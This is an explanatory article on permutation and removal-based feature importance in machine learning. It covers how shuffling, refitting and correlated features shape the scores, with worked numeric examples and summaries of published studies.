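# Perturbation-based feature importance: permutation scores and nested-subset rankings

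## What a feature importance score measures

A feature importance score measures how much one input of a predictive model matters. Engineers compute such scores to check what a model depends on, and scientists compute them in the hope of learning about the process behind the data. Many methods remove an input, or corrupt its value, and measure what changes. Because an input can matter in several senses, two sound methods can measure different things and give the same input very different scores.

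### Models, features, loss and held-out data

Here, a model is a function that takes a list of values and returns a prediction. The inputs that receive scores are its features, and the quantity to predict is the target. A feature may be a column in a table, a patch of pixels in a photograph, a word in a text, or a component inside a neural network whose activity feeds later stages. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a well-known table of bicycle rentals. The table covers 731 days and has 12 features, including temperature, season, humidity and day of the week. The target is the number of bicycles rented each day.

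A loss function turns a wrong prediction into a penalty. If the model predicts 5,000 bicycle rentals and customers make 4,700, the absolute loss is 300 and the squared loss is 90,000. The average loss over many days is the model's error. A learning method, or learner, searches for a model with low error on training data. Flexible learners can fit chance patterns in the training days, so analysts hold out some rows and measure the error on those. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it accounted for 90% of the variance in rentals on held-out days.

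They then scored the features in two ways. Permutation importance is the rise in the fixed model's error when one feature's values are shuffled across rows. Refitting importance, or LOCO (leave one covariate out), is the rise in error when the learner trains a new model without the feature. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 ranked in the top six both times, but in a different order. The order changed because shuffling disrupts a model that already relies on certain columns, while refitting lets a new model recover the lost information from the other eleven.

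### Important to a model, to a learner, or in the world

Suppose the bicycle table has two temperature columns, from two thermometers on the same roof with almost identical readings. Both columns carry the same information about how many people will cycle, but a model may use only the first. Filling the second column with arbitrary values would then change none of that model's predictions. Retraining the same learner on data from other days, or with the columns in another order, may produce a model that uses only the second.

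Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, which describes a software package for the R language, have names for these cases:

- *Model importance* concerns one fixed model and how it uses its features. A single test set is enough to estimate it.
- *Learner importance* concerns the learning method and the models it tends to produce from samples of a given size, so it usually takes repeated training on resampled data.
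- *Data-generating-process importance* concerns the real relation between features and target, as the best possible predictor would capture it. Nobody has that predictor, and in practice analysts put the strongest learner they can build in its place.

The thermometer case happens in real software. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) reports a run of LightGBM, a popular learner based on decision trees, on generated data in which feature B was a copy of feature A with very little noise added. B had no importance. Changing the order of the columns made B important and reduced A's importance to zero. Each set of scores fairly described the model it came from, but either set alone would have been a badly misleading guide to the data.

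Conversely, a model can depend on features unrelated to the target. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a fitted linear model included the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, where x2 was nearly a copy of x1 and neither was related to the target. The two halves nearly cancel on ordinary rows. Shuffling x1 alone stops them from cancelling, so the error rises and x1 gets a positive permutation importance.

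Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, write the distance between the truth and a computed score as a sum of two gaps:

true importance − computed score = (true importance − the fitted model's importance) + (the fitted model's importance − computed score)

More test rows shrink only the second gap; the first depends on how well the model fits. In simulations with several learners, *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) found that the fitted model's importance and the true importance were about the same size when the learner suited the data, but could differ materially when it did not. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, therefore warns that a feature that scores low in a bad model could be very important for a good one. Anyone who wants to use the scores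 to draw conclusions about the world should check the model's held-out error before looking at any score.

Importance would be ambiguous even with a perfect predictor, because a feature can be informative on its own, in addition to the others, or both. Suppose a lamp sometimes warms the roof thermometer, and the lamp's heat is also a column in the table. The lamp's heat is unrelated to cycling, but a good model will still use it, subtracting it from the thermometer's reading. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes such features, which are usually called suppressors.

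Some arithmetic makes the point sharper. Let the target equal the true air temperature, let the thermometer read air temperature plus lamp heat, and let those two quantities be independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The best possible squared errors are then:

| Features available | Best squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Lamp only | 1 |
| Thermometer only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 |

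The lamp is worth nothing on its own, since it leaves the error at 1, but it is worth 0.5 when added to the thermometer. The thermometer is worth 0.5 on its own and 1 when added to the lamp. The twin thermometers show the reverse pattern, because each is worth a lot alone and next to nothing once the other is present. According to Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the choice between these two values depends on the decision being made. A feature's value on its own suits screening cheap measurements or finding a substitute, and its added value suits deciding whether to collect one more measurement.

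A feature importance score does not establish cause. Sunglasses sales would probably predict bicycle hire well, but handing out free sunglasses would lead few people to hire bicycles. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) usefully suggest spelling out what an importance of zero would mean. It could mean that the model's output never changes with the feature, that the feature is statistically independent of the target, that the best achievable error is the same without the feature, or that intervening on the feature does not change the target's distribution. These are different claims, and Raskutti and colleagues argue that analysts should not swap methods or benchmark them against each other unless the methods share the same meaning of zero.

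### One prediction or all of them, output or error

A global score, such as permutation importance, describes a feature's role across a whole dataset. A local score describes its role in a single prediction. The two can differ a great deal. For example, wind speed may hardly matter over the year but dominate the forecast for the day of a storm.

Scores also differ in whether they measure a feature's effect on the model's output or on its error. Suppose the model forecasts 5,000 rentals for that Saturday, the forecast falls to 4,600 when a typical value replaces the day's humidity, and the true count is 4,700. Measured on the output, humidity contributed 400 rentals. Measured on the error, its score is −200, because the forecast missed by 300 with the real humidity and by only 100 with the typical value. Both scores are correct, since humidity had a large effect on the forecast but made it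 less accurate.

An overfitted model has memorised chance patterns in its training data, so across a whole dataset the features it uses differ from the features that help it predict new cases. The *Feature Importance* chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a model overfitted to 50 features of random numbers. The features look important on the training data because the model uses them, but shuffling them on unseen data barely changes the error. Molnar declines to call either result the right one, which seems fair, since the training-data score shows what the model uses. But to claim that a feature helps with new cases, one needs the score from unseen data. Scores based on the model's output are less sensitive to the choice of data, as mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* notes of Shapley values, because they don't compare predictions with true values.

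Error-based scores also exist for single predictions. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) presents one that alters a feature in one row and compares the errors of a model that was not trained on that row. It is meant to find the features behind local mistakes. Popular local methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, measure how features affect the model's output rather than its error.

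A high local score doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned to use the feature to predict the class. Clark and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The classifiers trained on the first version clearly exploited the watermark, since their chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was uninformative. Five attribution methods then scored every pixel by passing derivatives or similar signals backwards through the network, rather than by removing features. All five highlighted the watermark regardless of what the classifier had learned. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than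 45% of the variation in the watermark area's share of importance, while its relation to the class during training explained at most 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience drives these scores. However, classifiers trained without watermarks also did worse when one appeared, scoring 0.85 on the first version's test images and 0.90 on clean ones. The watermark therefore did disturb their outputs, and a map that highlights it is not plainly wrong about the model, but the highlighting does not show that the model learned a shortcut.

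### The three choices behind every removal-based score

Most models cannot run with a feature missing. The bicycle model needs all 12 values to make a forecast, so "removing" humidity needs a more specific definition. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reviewed 26 published methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found that three choices are enough to specify each one.

The first choice is how to remove the feature. A method can replace it with a zero or a default value, draw a value from the feature's own column, draw one that fits the features still present, or train a separate model without the feature. When the model stays fixed, this choice is called the replacement rule. Some rules leave part of the feature's information in place. Blurring a photograph, for example, removes fine detail but leaves a mountain recognisable, and Covert and colleagues argue that it only partly counts as removal.

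The next choice is which model behaviour to measure, which can be one prediction, the loss on one prediction, or the average loss over a dataset. This choice and the removal rule together determine a value u(S) for every set S of features that the model may keep. When the behaviour is a loss, u(S) is the negative of that loss, so that more informative sets have higher values.

The last choice is the summary, and it exists because there are far too many sets to look at. Twelve features already give 2¹² = 4,096 of them. The cheapest summary removes one feature at a time:

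score of feature i = u(all features) − u(all features except i)

Others add a single feature to the empty set, average over many sets, or pick out one good set and report that.

| Method | How the feature goes | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Draws from its own column | Average loss | Remove one at a time |
| Refitting importance (LOCO) | New model trained without it | Average loss | Remove one at a time |
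| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Remove one at a time |
| SHAP | Draws from the data, with or without regard to the kept features | One prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Draws that fit the kept features | Average loss | Shapley value |
| L2X | Second model trained to cope with gaps | Match with the full output | Best subset of size k |

The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. The framework also accounts for the two bicycle rankings. Permutation importance and LOCO measure the same model behaviour and summarise it in the same way, and differ only in how they remove the feature.

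Perturbation methods replace a feature's value, keep the model fixed, and measure the change in output or error. Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to a feature, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in the feature. Shapley methods average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

### Scores, rankings and best subsets

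A score assigns a number to each feature. A ranking keeps only the order of those numbers, not how far apart they are. A best subset of size k is instead the set of k features that, kept together, gives the highest u(S). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) formulate this optimisation problem in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*. The 12 bicycle features have 792 subsets of size 5. With a few hundred features, exhaustive search is infeasible at most subset sizes.

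The k features with the highest importance scores may not be the best subset of size k. Suppose the target is 1 if two fair coin tosses differ and 0 if they match, and a third feature matches the target 75% of the time. A model with all three features is 100% accurate. Refitting without one of the coins lowers accuracy to 75%, so each coin scores 0.25. Refitting without the third feature leaves it at 100%, so that feature scores 0. The two coins are the best pair, but the third feature, though ranked last, is the best single feature, with 75% accuracy against 50% for either coin.

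No other ranking of these three features would do better at every size, because the best pair does not contain the best single feature. A ranking always produces nested subsets, so its top feature is in its top two, its top two are in its top three, and so on. When the best subsets of each size are not nested, any single ranking used for every budget k will be worse than the best subset at some sizes, and whoever chooses the ranking must decide which sizes those are.

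## How to compute permutation importance

To compute permutation importance, you need a trained model, a dataset with known targets, and a loss function. The model stays fixed, so the calculation only involves making predictions and comparing them with the targets.

### The algorithm

1. Run the model on the table and record its average loss. This is the baseline error.
2. Shuffle one feature's values across the rows, leaving the other columns and the target in place.
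3. Run the model on the altered table and record the new average loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles, K times in all, and average the K losses.
5. Subtract the baseline error to get the feature's score.
6. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

As a formula:

score of feature j = (error after shuffle 1 + … + error after shuffle K) / K − baseline error

Metrics in scikit-learn, such as accuracy, are higher for better models, so the library subtracts the score after shuffling from the original score. A positive importance still means that shuffling made the model worse.

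Shuffling a column keeps its values, and therefore its mean and spread, but breaks their pairing with the target. It also breaks their pairing with the other features, which causes trouble when features are correlated. If several columns encode one feature, such as seven yes/no columns for the day of the week, they should be shuffled as a block. Otherwise some rows will have two days and others none. With 12 features and 30 shuffles each, the procedure takes 361 passes through the data and no retraining.

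A four-row table is small enough to check by hand. The model 2·x1 + x2 predicts every target exactly, so the baseline error is 0.

| x1 | x2 | Target | x1 after one shuffle | New prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

This shuffle gives x1 a score of 4. Changing the x2 column from 0, 1, 0, 1 to 1, 0, 1, 0 moves every prediction by 1, so x2 scores 1. On this evidence x1 is four times as important as x2.

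Other shuffles give very different scores. The 24 possible shuffles of x1 produce scores from 0, when every value stays in place, to 20, when the column is reversed, with an average of 10. For x2, the possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The averages differ by a factor of 20 rather than 4, so one shuffle is not enough here.

### From random forests to any model

Breiman (2001) introduced permutation importance for random forests in *Random Forests*. Each tree in a random forest trains on rows drawn with replacement from the training data. This leaves out about a third of the rows, called the tree's out-of-bag rows, which serve as its test set. To score a feature, Breiman shuffled its values among each tree's out-of-bag rows and had the tree classify those rows. The final prediction for each row was the most common class predicted by the trees that had not trained on it.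 The feature's score was the percentage increase in the misclassification rate over the out-of-bag rate without shuffling.

One of Breiman's forests predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest trained on that issue alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16. On diabetes data, the scores were a poorer guide to which variables to keep. The variable with the highest score gave an error of 29.7% on its own. Adding the second-highest reduced the error only to 29.4%, whereas adding the third-highest instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman thought this was because the second variable carried some of the same information as the first.

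A common variant computes the rise in error separately for each tree and averages the results. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) shows that this is close to the general algorithm above, which uses one fixed model instead of many trees and averages over shuffles instead of over trees.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave permutation importance a definition that does not depend on forests. They imagine drawing two independent rows from the same population and giving the second row the first row's value of the feature. The expected loss after this switch, divided by the expected loss without it, is the model's reliance on the feature:

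model reliance = loss after switching / original loss

A reliance of 1 means that switching does not change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means that switching doubles it. The feature can also be a group of columns.

Fisher and colleagues estimate the switched loss from every pairing of two different rows instead of from random shuffles. The four-row table has 12 such pairings, which give average losses of 13.3 for x1 and 0.67 for x2. Random shuffles give lower averages, 10 and 0.5, because a shuffle leaves, on average, one row with its own value, and that row contributes no rise in error. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022) prove in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* that multiplying the shuffle average by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of rows, removes this bias. The factor is 4/3 here, but with 1,000 rows it raises scores by only 0.1%. It never changes a ranking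 because it multiplies every feature's score equally.

A large table can have too many pairings to compute, so Fisher and colleagues also offer a shortcut that splits the table in half and swaps the column between the halves. On the four rows, this gives 16 for x1. It gives 0 for x2 because both halves contain the x2 values 0 and 1 in the same order. The shortcut is right on average over random samples, but a single result from a small table can be far off.

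### Impurity scores

Software for tree-based models often reports impurity importance by default instead of permutation importance. A decision tree splits its training rows into groups whose targets are more alike, and impurity measures how mixed the targets in a group are. For numerical targets, it is usually the variance. A feature's impurity importance is the total drop in impurity from all the splits that use it, averaged over the trees. It takes almost no extra computation because training already calculates these drops.

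But the score is computed on the training rows, so it also counts splits that fit chance patterns. A column with many distinct values can be split in many places, and some of those splits will reduce impurity by chance. In DataScience+'s *Random forest variable importance in R*, a column of random noise with 50 categories ranked second on impurity in all eight runs with different random seeds. The five real predictors ranked highest on permutation importance, and all four noise columns scored below zero.

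scikit-learn's documentation states that permutation scores are free of this bias towards features with many values. That is too strong for forests. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, cite work by Strobl and colleagues from 2007 which found that out-of-bag permutation scores can also favour features with many categories. Permutation importance still has two clear advantages, which are that it works on unseen data and that it applies to any model.

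### The rule for linear models

The averages of 10 and 0.5 follow from a short derivation. Suppose a linear model has coefficient b on some feature, and a shuffle gives row i the value from row m. The prediction for row i then changes by b·(x_m − x_i). If the model was exact before the shuffle, the squared error for row i rises from 0 to b²·(x_m − x_i)².

Over all shuffles, each value in the column is equally likely to land in row i. The expected score is therefore b² times the average squared gap between two values picked at random from the column. Each value's deviation from the mean has an average square equal to the variance, and for two independent picks the product of the deviations averages zero, so the average squared gap is twice the variance:

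expected score = 2 × coefficient² × variance

In the example, x1 has coefficient 2 and variance 1.25, so its importance is 2 × 2² × 1.25 = 10. For x2, with coefficient 1 and variance 0.25, it is 2 × 1² × 0.25 = 0.5. The importance of x1 is 20 times as large because its squared coefficient is four times as large and its variance is five times as large.

The fit does not have to be exact. If the target in row i differs from the prediction by a residual e_i, the new squared error is (e_i − b·(x_m − x_i))². Expanding the square and averaging gives the same expression as before plus 2b times the covariance between the residuals and the feature. Fitting a linear model by least squares makes that covariance zero on the training rows. Hooker and Mentch state the result as a theorem for such models, using a sum over rows instead of the average used here. The correlation between features does not appear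 in the formula. More flexible models, such as forests and neural networks, have no such guarantee.

### When the rise in error equals the change in output

For squared loss, a similar expansion connects the effect on the error with the effect on the output. Write f for the original prediction, f′ for the prediction after shuffling and y for the target. Then

(y − f′)² − (y − f)² = (f − f′)² + 2(y − f)(f − f′)

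If the model predicts perfectly, y − f is zero and the last term disappears, so permutation importance equals the average squared change in the model's output. With a noisy target, the two are still equal on average if the model predicts the target's true mean for each combination of features, because the noise in the last term averages out. Otherwise they can differ, as in the humidity example.

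Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, use this equality to connect permutation importance with sensitivity analysis, the study of how a simulation's inputs affect its output. In that field, an input's total index is the average output variance that remains when all the other inputs are fixed. When the predictor is perfect, the loss is squared error and the features are independent, permutation importance equals twice the total index.

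With correlated features, the equality holds for a modified index that lets the feature vary independently of the others. In the four-row table, the modified indices are 5 for x1 and 0.25 for x2, half of the permutation scores. The classical index allows only values that occur together with the fixed values of the other features. Once x2 is known, x1 has two possible values with variance 1, so its classical index is 2² × 1 = 4. Once x1 is known, x2 has only one possible value, so its classical index is 0 even though the model uses x2.

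### Data, metric, scale and number of shuffles

The linear rule also shows how far scores from training and held-out rows can differ. Suppose least squares gives a column of pure noise the coefficient b. On the training rows, the score is 2b² times the column's variance, which is positive. On held-out rows, the expected score is zero, because the useless term adds as much squared error before the shuffle as after it. More generally, if the features are independent, the expected score on held-out rows is 2 × fitted coefficient × true coefficient × variance. This is negative when the fitted coefficient has the wrong sign, in which case shuffling reduces the expected error. Small negative scores also arise by chance.

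Fisher and colleagues prove that permutation scores computed on the training rows come close to their population values if the sample is large enough relative to the flexibility of the model class. Few analysts can check that condition for a forest or a neural network, so held-out or out-of-bag rows are the safer default.

The metric affects how far apart the scores are and sometimes their order. With absolute instead of squared error, the average scores in the four-row table are 2.5 and 0.5, so x1 leads by a factor of 5 rather than 20. Squared error gives more weight to features that occasionally cause large mistakes. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model predicts diabetes progression, and each feature is shuffled 30 times on held-out rows. When the metric is R², the share of variance explained, four features score more than two standard deviations above zero. When the metric is absolute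 percentage error, all of them except the patient's sex still do.

For classifiers, the misclassification rate is a coarse measure because it changes only when a predicted class changes. According to the SAS manual page *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler abandoned it in 2003 as too volatile when there are many variables, and recommended the margin instead. The margin is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. If shuffling lowers the true class's probability from 0.95 to 0.60 in a two-class problem, the prediction remains correct, so the misclassification rate does not change, but the margin falls from 0.90 to 0.20.

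Differences and ratios rank the features within one model in the same order, since every feature has the same baseline error, but they can give different results when comparing models. If shuffling raises one model's error from 1 to 3 and another's from 10 to 14, the second has the larger difference (4 against 2) but the smaller ratio (1.4 against 3). A difference keeps the units of the loss, which helps when those units are meaningful, such as bicycles or money. A ratio has no units, but it is undefined when the baseline error is zero, as in the four-row table, and unstable when the baseline is close to zero.

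Using more shuffles reduces only the noise from shuffling. Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026), whose system *FORTE* finds removable features in Pinterest's recommendation models, note that one shuffle already gives the right answer on average, and that averaging R shuffles divides the variance by R. In the four-row table, a single shuffle of x1 has a standard deviation of 5.8 around the average of 10, and averaging 30 shuffles reduces it to about 1.1.

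More rows also make the score less noisy. For an exact linear model tested on n rows, the standard deviation of a one-shuffle score is the average score divided by √(n − 1), so it falls from 58% of the average score with four rows to about 1% with 10,000. Real models also have residuals, which can align by chance with the shuffled column, and this adds noise that matters most for weak features. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) used 30 shuffles per feature on its validation set. Arun and colleagues instead use one shuffle and more rows, which is sensible when data are plentiful and each pass through the model takes a lot of compute. Neither approach captures the uncertainty from the particular test rows or the particular model, which requires a different kind of confidence interval.

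### Model class reliance

Equally good models can depend on different features, as with the twin thermometers, so Fisher and colleagues also compute a range of scores. They choose a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, then collect every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature within the set.

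If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class depends on the feature. A wide range means the data don't determine how much a good model must depend on it.

Two identical thermometer columns can produce a wide range of permutation importance. Suppose the target is the temperature plus noise, and the temperature has variance 1. The prediction b × (first reading) + (1 − b) × (second reading) is the same for every b. But shuffling the first column raises the squared error by 2b², which is 0 for b = 0, 2 for b = 1 and 18 for b = 3. This increase has no upper bound unless the coefficients are limited.

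Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. They had the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, but could not inspect the tool. They therefore studied models that predicted the COMPAS score itself, allowing a loss about 10% above the reference model's:

| Features shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range across good models |
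|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Shuffling race and sex raises squared error by no more than 56% for any model in the set. This range does not overlap with the range for the other three features, which supports the conclusion that race and sex matter less to the COMPAS score than those features do. Extending this conclusion to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some good model in the class relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS relies on that group or on unmeasured stand-ins for it. Nobody outside the company could check this assumption.

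Finding the two ends of the range is hard. Fisher and colleagues gave practical procedures for linear models and a family of smooth nonlinear ones, but left neural networks as an open problem. For small decision trees, later researchers can list the good models directly. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings from the single best tree with rankings from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees, scoring each feature by the effect of leaving it out. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, reached 0.7 on only five datasets. When the best 100 trees replaced the single best tree, it reached 0.7 on 17. Using a modest number of good models can therefore correct much of what is peculiar to a single model's ranking.

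The range also depends on which model classes the analyst includes. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds Rashomon sets from several model classes and computes permutation importance for every member. On one task, the scores agreed across the mixed set, but a set restricted to decision trees contained models with negative scores for some features. A neural network could apparently solve that task perfectly, so some of the disagreement among the trees may have come from the limits of trees rather than from ambiguity in the data.

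## Why shuffling misleads when features are correlated

When features are independent, shuffling one column produces rows as plausible as the real ones. When two features are correlated, shuffling one breaks the link between them, and many shuffled rows combine values that never occur together. The model then has to extrapolate, or predict on feature combinations far from its training data, so the score partly measures how the model behaves there.

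### Combinations that do not occur

Shuffling correlated features can create impossible rows. Hooker and Mentch point out that in a medical table with columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. In *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), a formula links the features. The density of an image is the base-10 logarithm of its size divided by the product of its width and length. If shuffling doubles the width in a row, the density should fall by about 0.3, but it stays the same, so the row describes an event that never happens in nature.

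Even an ordinary correlation between features can make shuffling produce unrealistic rows. Suppose two normally distributed features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between them has variance 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in the real data and variance 2 after one of them is shuffled. The two features then differ by 3 or more in about 3% of the shuffled rows, compared with about one in 50 billion real rows.

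### A simulation with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences in a simulation, and Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, took the analysis further. They generated ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a target equal to a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Two features, x1 and x2, had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and the rest were always independent. Because the true function is linear, the rule of 2 × coefficient² × variance gives the score that a perfect model would produce, whatever the correlation:

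| Feature | Coefficient | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| x10 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| x9 | 1.2 | 0.240 |
| x1 and x2 (the pair) | 1 | 0.167 each |
| x3, x4 and x5 | 1 | 0.167 each |
| x8 | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| x7 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| x6 | 0 | 0 |

They fitted three models to 2,000 rows: a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units. They then shuffled each feature in the training rows, computed out-of-bag scores for the forest as well, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. With independent features, all three models ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network placed x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They often placed the pair above x9 too, even though x9's correct score is 44% higher. The linear model's ranking did not change.

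A linear model applies the same coefficients everywhere, including in regions with no data. In this simulation the true function was also linear, so the model's predictions for the shuffled rows were nearly right. Linear models are not always this accurate on shuffled rows. With few rows or a lot of noise, strong correlation would make the coefficients unreliable, as in the earlier example of two near-identical features unrelated to the target.

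A second experiment used a lower coefficient of 0.8 for x1 and x2, so the pair should have ranked below x3, x4 and x5. The correlation ranged from 0 to 0.9 and the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, correlation lifted the pair above the three stronger features. Adding rows eliminated this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. With rank 1 as the least important feature, the pair's average rank should have been 4, but it never fell below 5 at strong correlations.

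### How trees and neural networks go wrong

Hooker and colleagues used a simpler case to find the cause. The target was x1 plus a little noise, so x2 had no effect, and the two features again had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests on 200 rows and repeated this 100 times. The average prediction correctly depended on x1 alone in regions with data, but it depended on both features away from those regions.

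A tree's splits divide the feature space into boxes, called leaves. For any row, the tree predicts the average target of the training rows in the same leaf. When two features are correlated, the training rows lie along a diagonal, leaving two corners of the space empty. A leaf that covers an empty corner must also contain some training rows, which can come from either end of the diagonal.

Suppose a toy forest has two trees, x2 is almost equal to x1, and the target equals x1. Each tree makes a single split at 0.5, the first on x1 and the second on x2. Real forests contain both kinds of tree because each split considers only a random selection of the features, so x2 is often used in place of x1.

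| Row | x1 | x2 | True value | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After shuffling x2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The second tree sends the shuffled row to a leaf whose training rows all have high values of both features. Shuffling either x1 or x2 raises the mean squared error over all rows by 0.031. The correct scores are 0.167 for x1 and 0 for x2.

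This explains how an irrelevant feature gets a positive score, but not why x1 and x2 both rose in importance in the ten-feature simulation, where both had real effects. Hooker and colleagues attribute that to how often the trees split on them. Because x1 and x2 are positively correlated, a split on either one separates rows that differ in both. Across the data, the target rises by about 1.9 for each increase of 1 in x1, compared with 1.5 for x10. The trees therefore split on the pair more often than either coefficient warrants, and shuffling one of the two moves the predictions too far.

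Neural networks go wrong less systematically. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on the problem in which only x1 matters, and the standard deviation between the networks' predictions was much larger away from the data. They suspect the networks behave somewhat like high-degree polynomials, which swing widely outside the range of their data. These swings raise importance scores based on squared error, because errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If the prediction for a shuffled row is 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, the squared error is 0.09 either way.

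Hooker and colleagues also found a large disagreement in a real dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it in a random forest's out-of-bag rows, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and then trained a new forest. An analyst choosing features by the first score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, possibly making later models worse. Extrapolation may not explain the whole difference, because refitting also changes what the score measures.

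### When more data does not help

Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, tested whether larger samples correct the ranking. Survival analysis predicts the time until an event, such as an infection, when some participants leave the study before it happens. In their simulation, the logarithm of the survival time was 0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2 − 0.15·x3 plus noise. A fourth feature, x4, had no effect, and they set its correlation with x1 to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They generated 500 datasets at each size from 500 to 3,000 rows, fitted forests designed for survival data, and counted how often x4 correctly ranked last.

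When the features were uncorrelated, permutation importance ranked x4 last more often as the datasets grew. Moderate to strong correlation made it less accurate, and at a correlation of 0.9 the proportion of correct rankings did not appear to rise with sample size. A score based on leaving x4 out of the model became more accurate with more data at every correlation. The correct value for x4 is zero under both scores, so a difference in definition cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

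The test is demanding because x3 has a weak effect, so a small inflated score is enough to rank x4 above it. Still, the failure makes sense because new rows come from the same narrow band as the old ones, and six times as much data leaves the empty corners almost as empty as before.

### Correlation can also change the correct score

Early simulation studies gave conflicting results on whether correlation raises or lowers permutation importance. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, analyzed additive models, in which the target is a sum of separate functions of each feature plus noise. They proved that for a perfect additive model, a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its own term. The rule for linear models is a special case.

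Now suppose that two features and the target are jointly normal with variance 1. Each feature has correlation τ with the target and correlation c with the other feature. By symmetry both have the same coefficient b in the best linear model. A feature's correlation with the target comes partly from its own coefficient and partly from the other feature's, so τ = b + b·c. Therefore b = τ/(1 + c), and

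importance of each feature = 2 × (τ/(1 + c))²

With τ = 0.7, the importance is 0.98 when c = 0, 0.44 when c = 0.5 and 0.27 when c = 0.9. The importance falls because the two features contain overlapping information about the target, so each has a smaller coefficient, even though the predictions are still sound.

This differs from the simulation in which correlation raised scores because the two set-ups hold different things constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each feature's correlation with the target, so the coefficients shrink as the features become more correlated with each other. Hooker and colleagues fix the coefficients, so the correct scores stay the same, and the increase they observed came from errors in the fitted models.

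Correlation between features can have a large effect on rankings even with a perfect model. The two correlated features each score 0.27, although their correlation with the target is 0.7. A third feature, independent of them and with a correlation of only 0.5 with the target, scores 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, nearly twice as much. Removing one of the correlated features and refitting the model raises the other's score to 0.98, which is why Gregorutti and colleagues recommend recomputing the scores after each elimination.

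Each feature's score falls as the correlated group grows. For p features that all have correlation c with one another, the denominator becomes 1 − c + p·c. With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, each feature scores 0.44 in a group of two, 0.11 in a group of five and 0.001 in a group of 62. An analyst who deletes every feature with a score near zero could delete the whole group and lose most of the model's accuracy.

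Negative correlation has the opposite effect. With τ = 0.3, each feature's importance rises from 0.18 at c = 0 to 0.72 at c = −0.5. The two features tend to move in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the model needs large coefficients on both.

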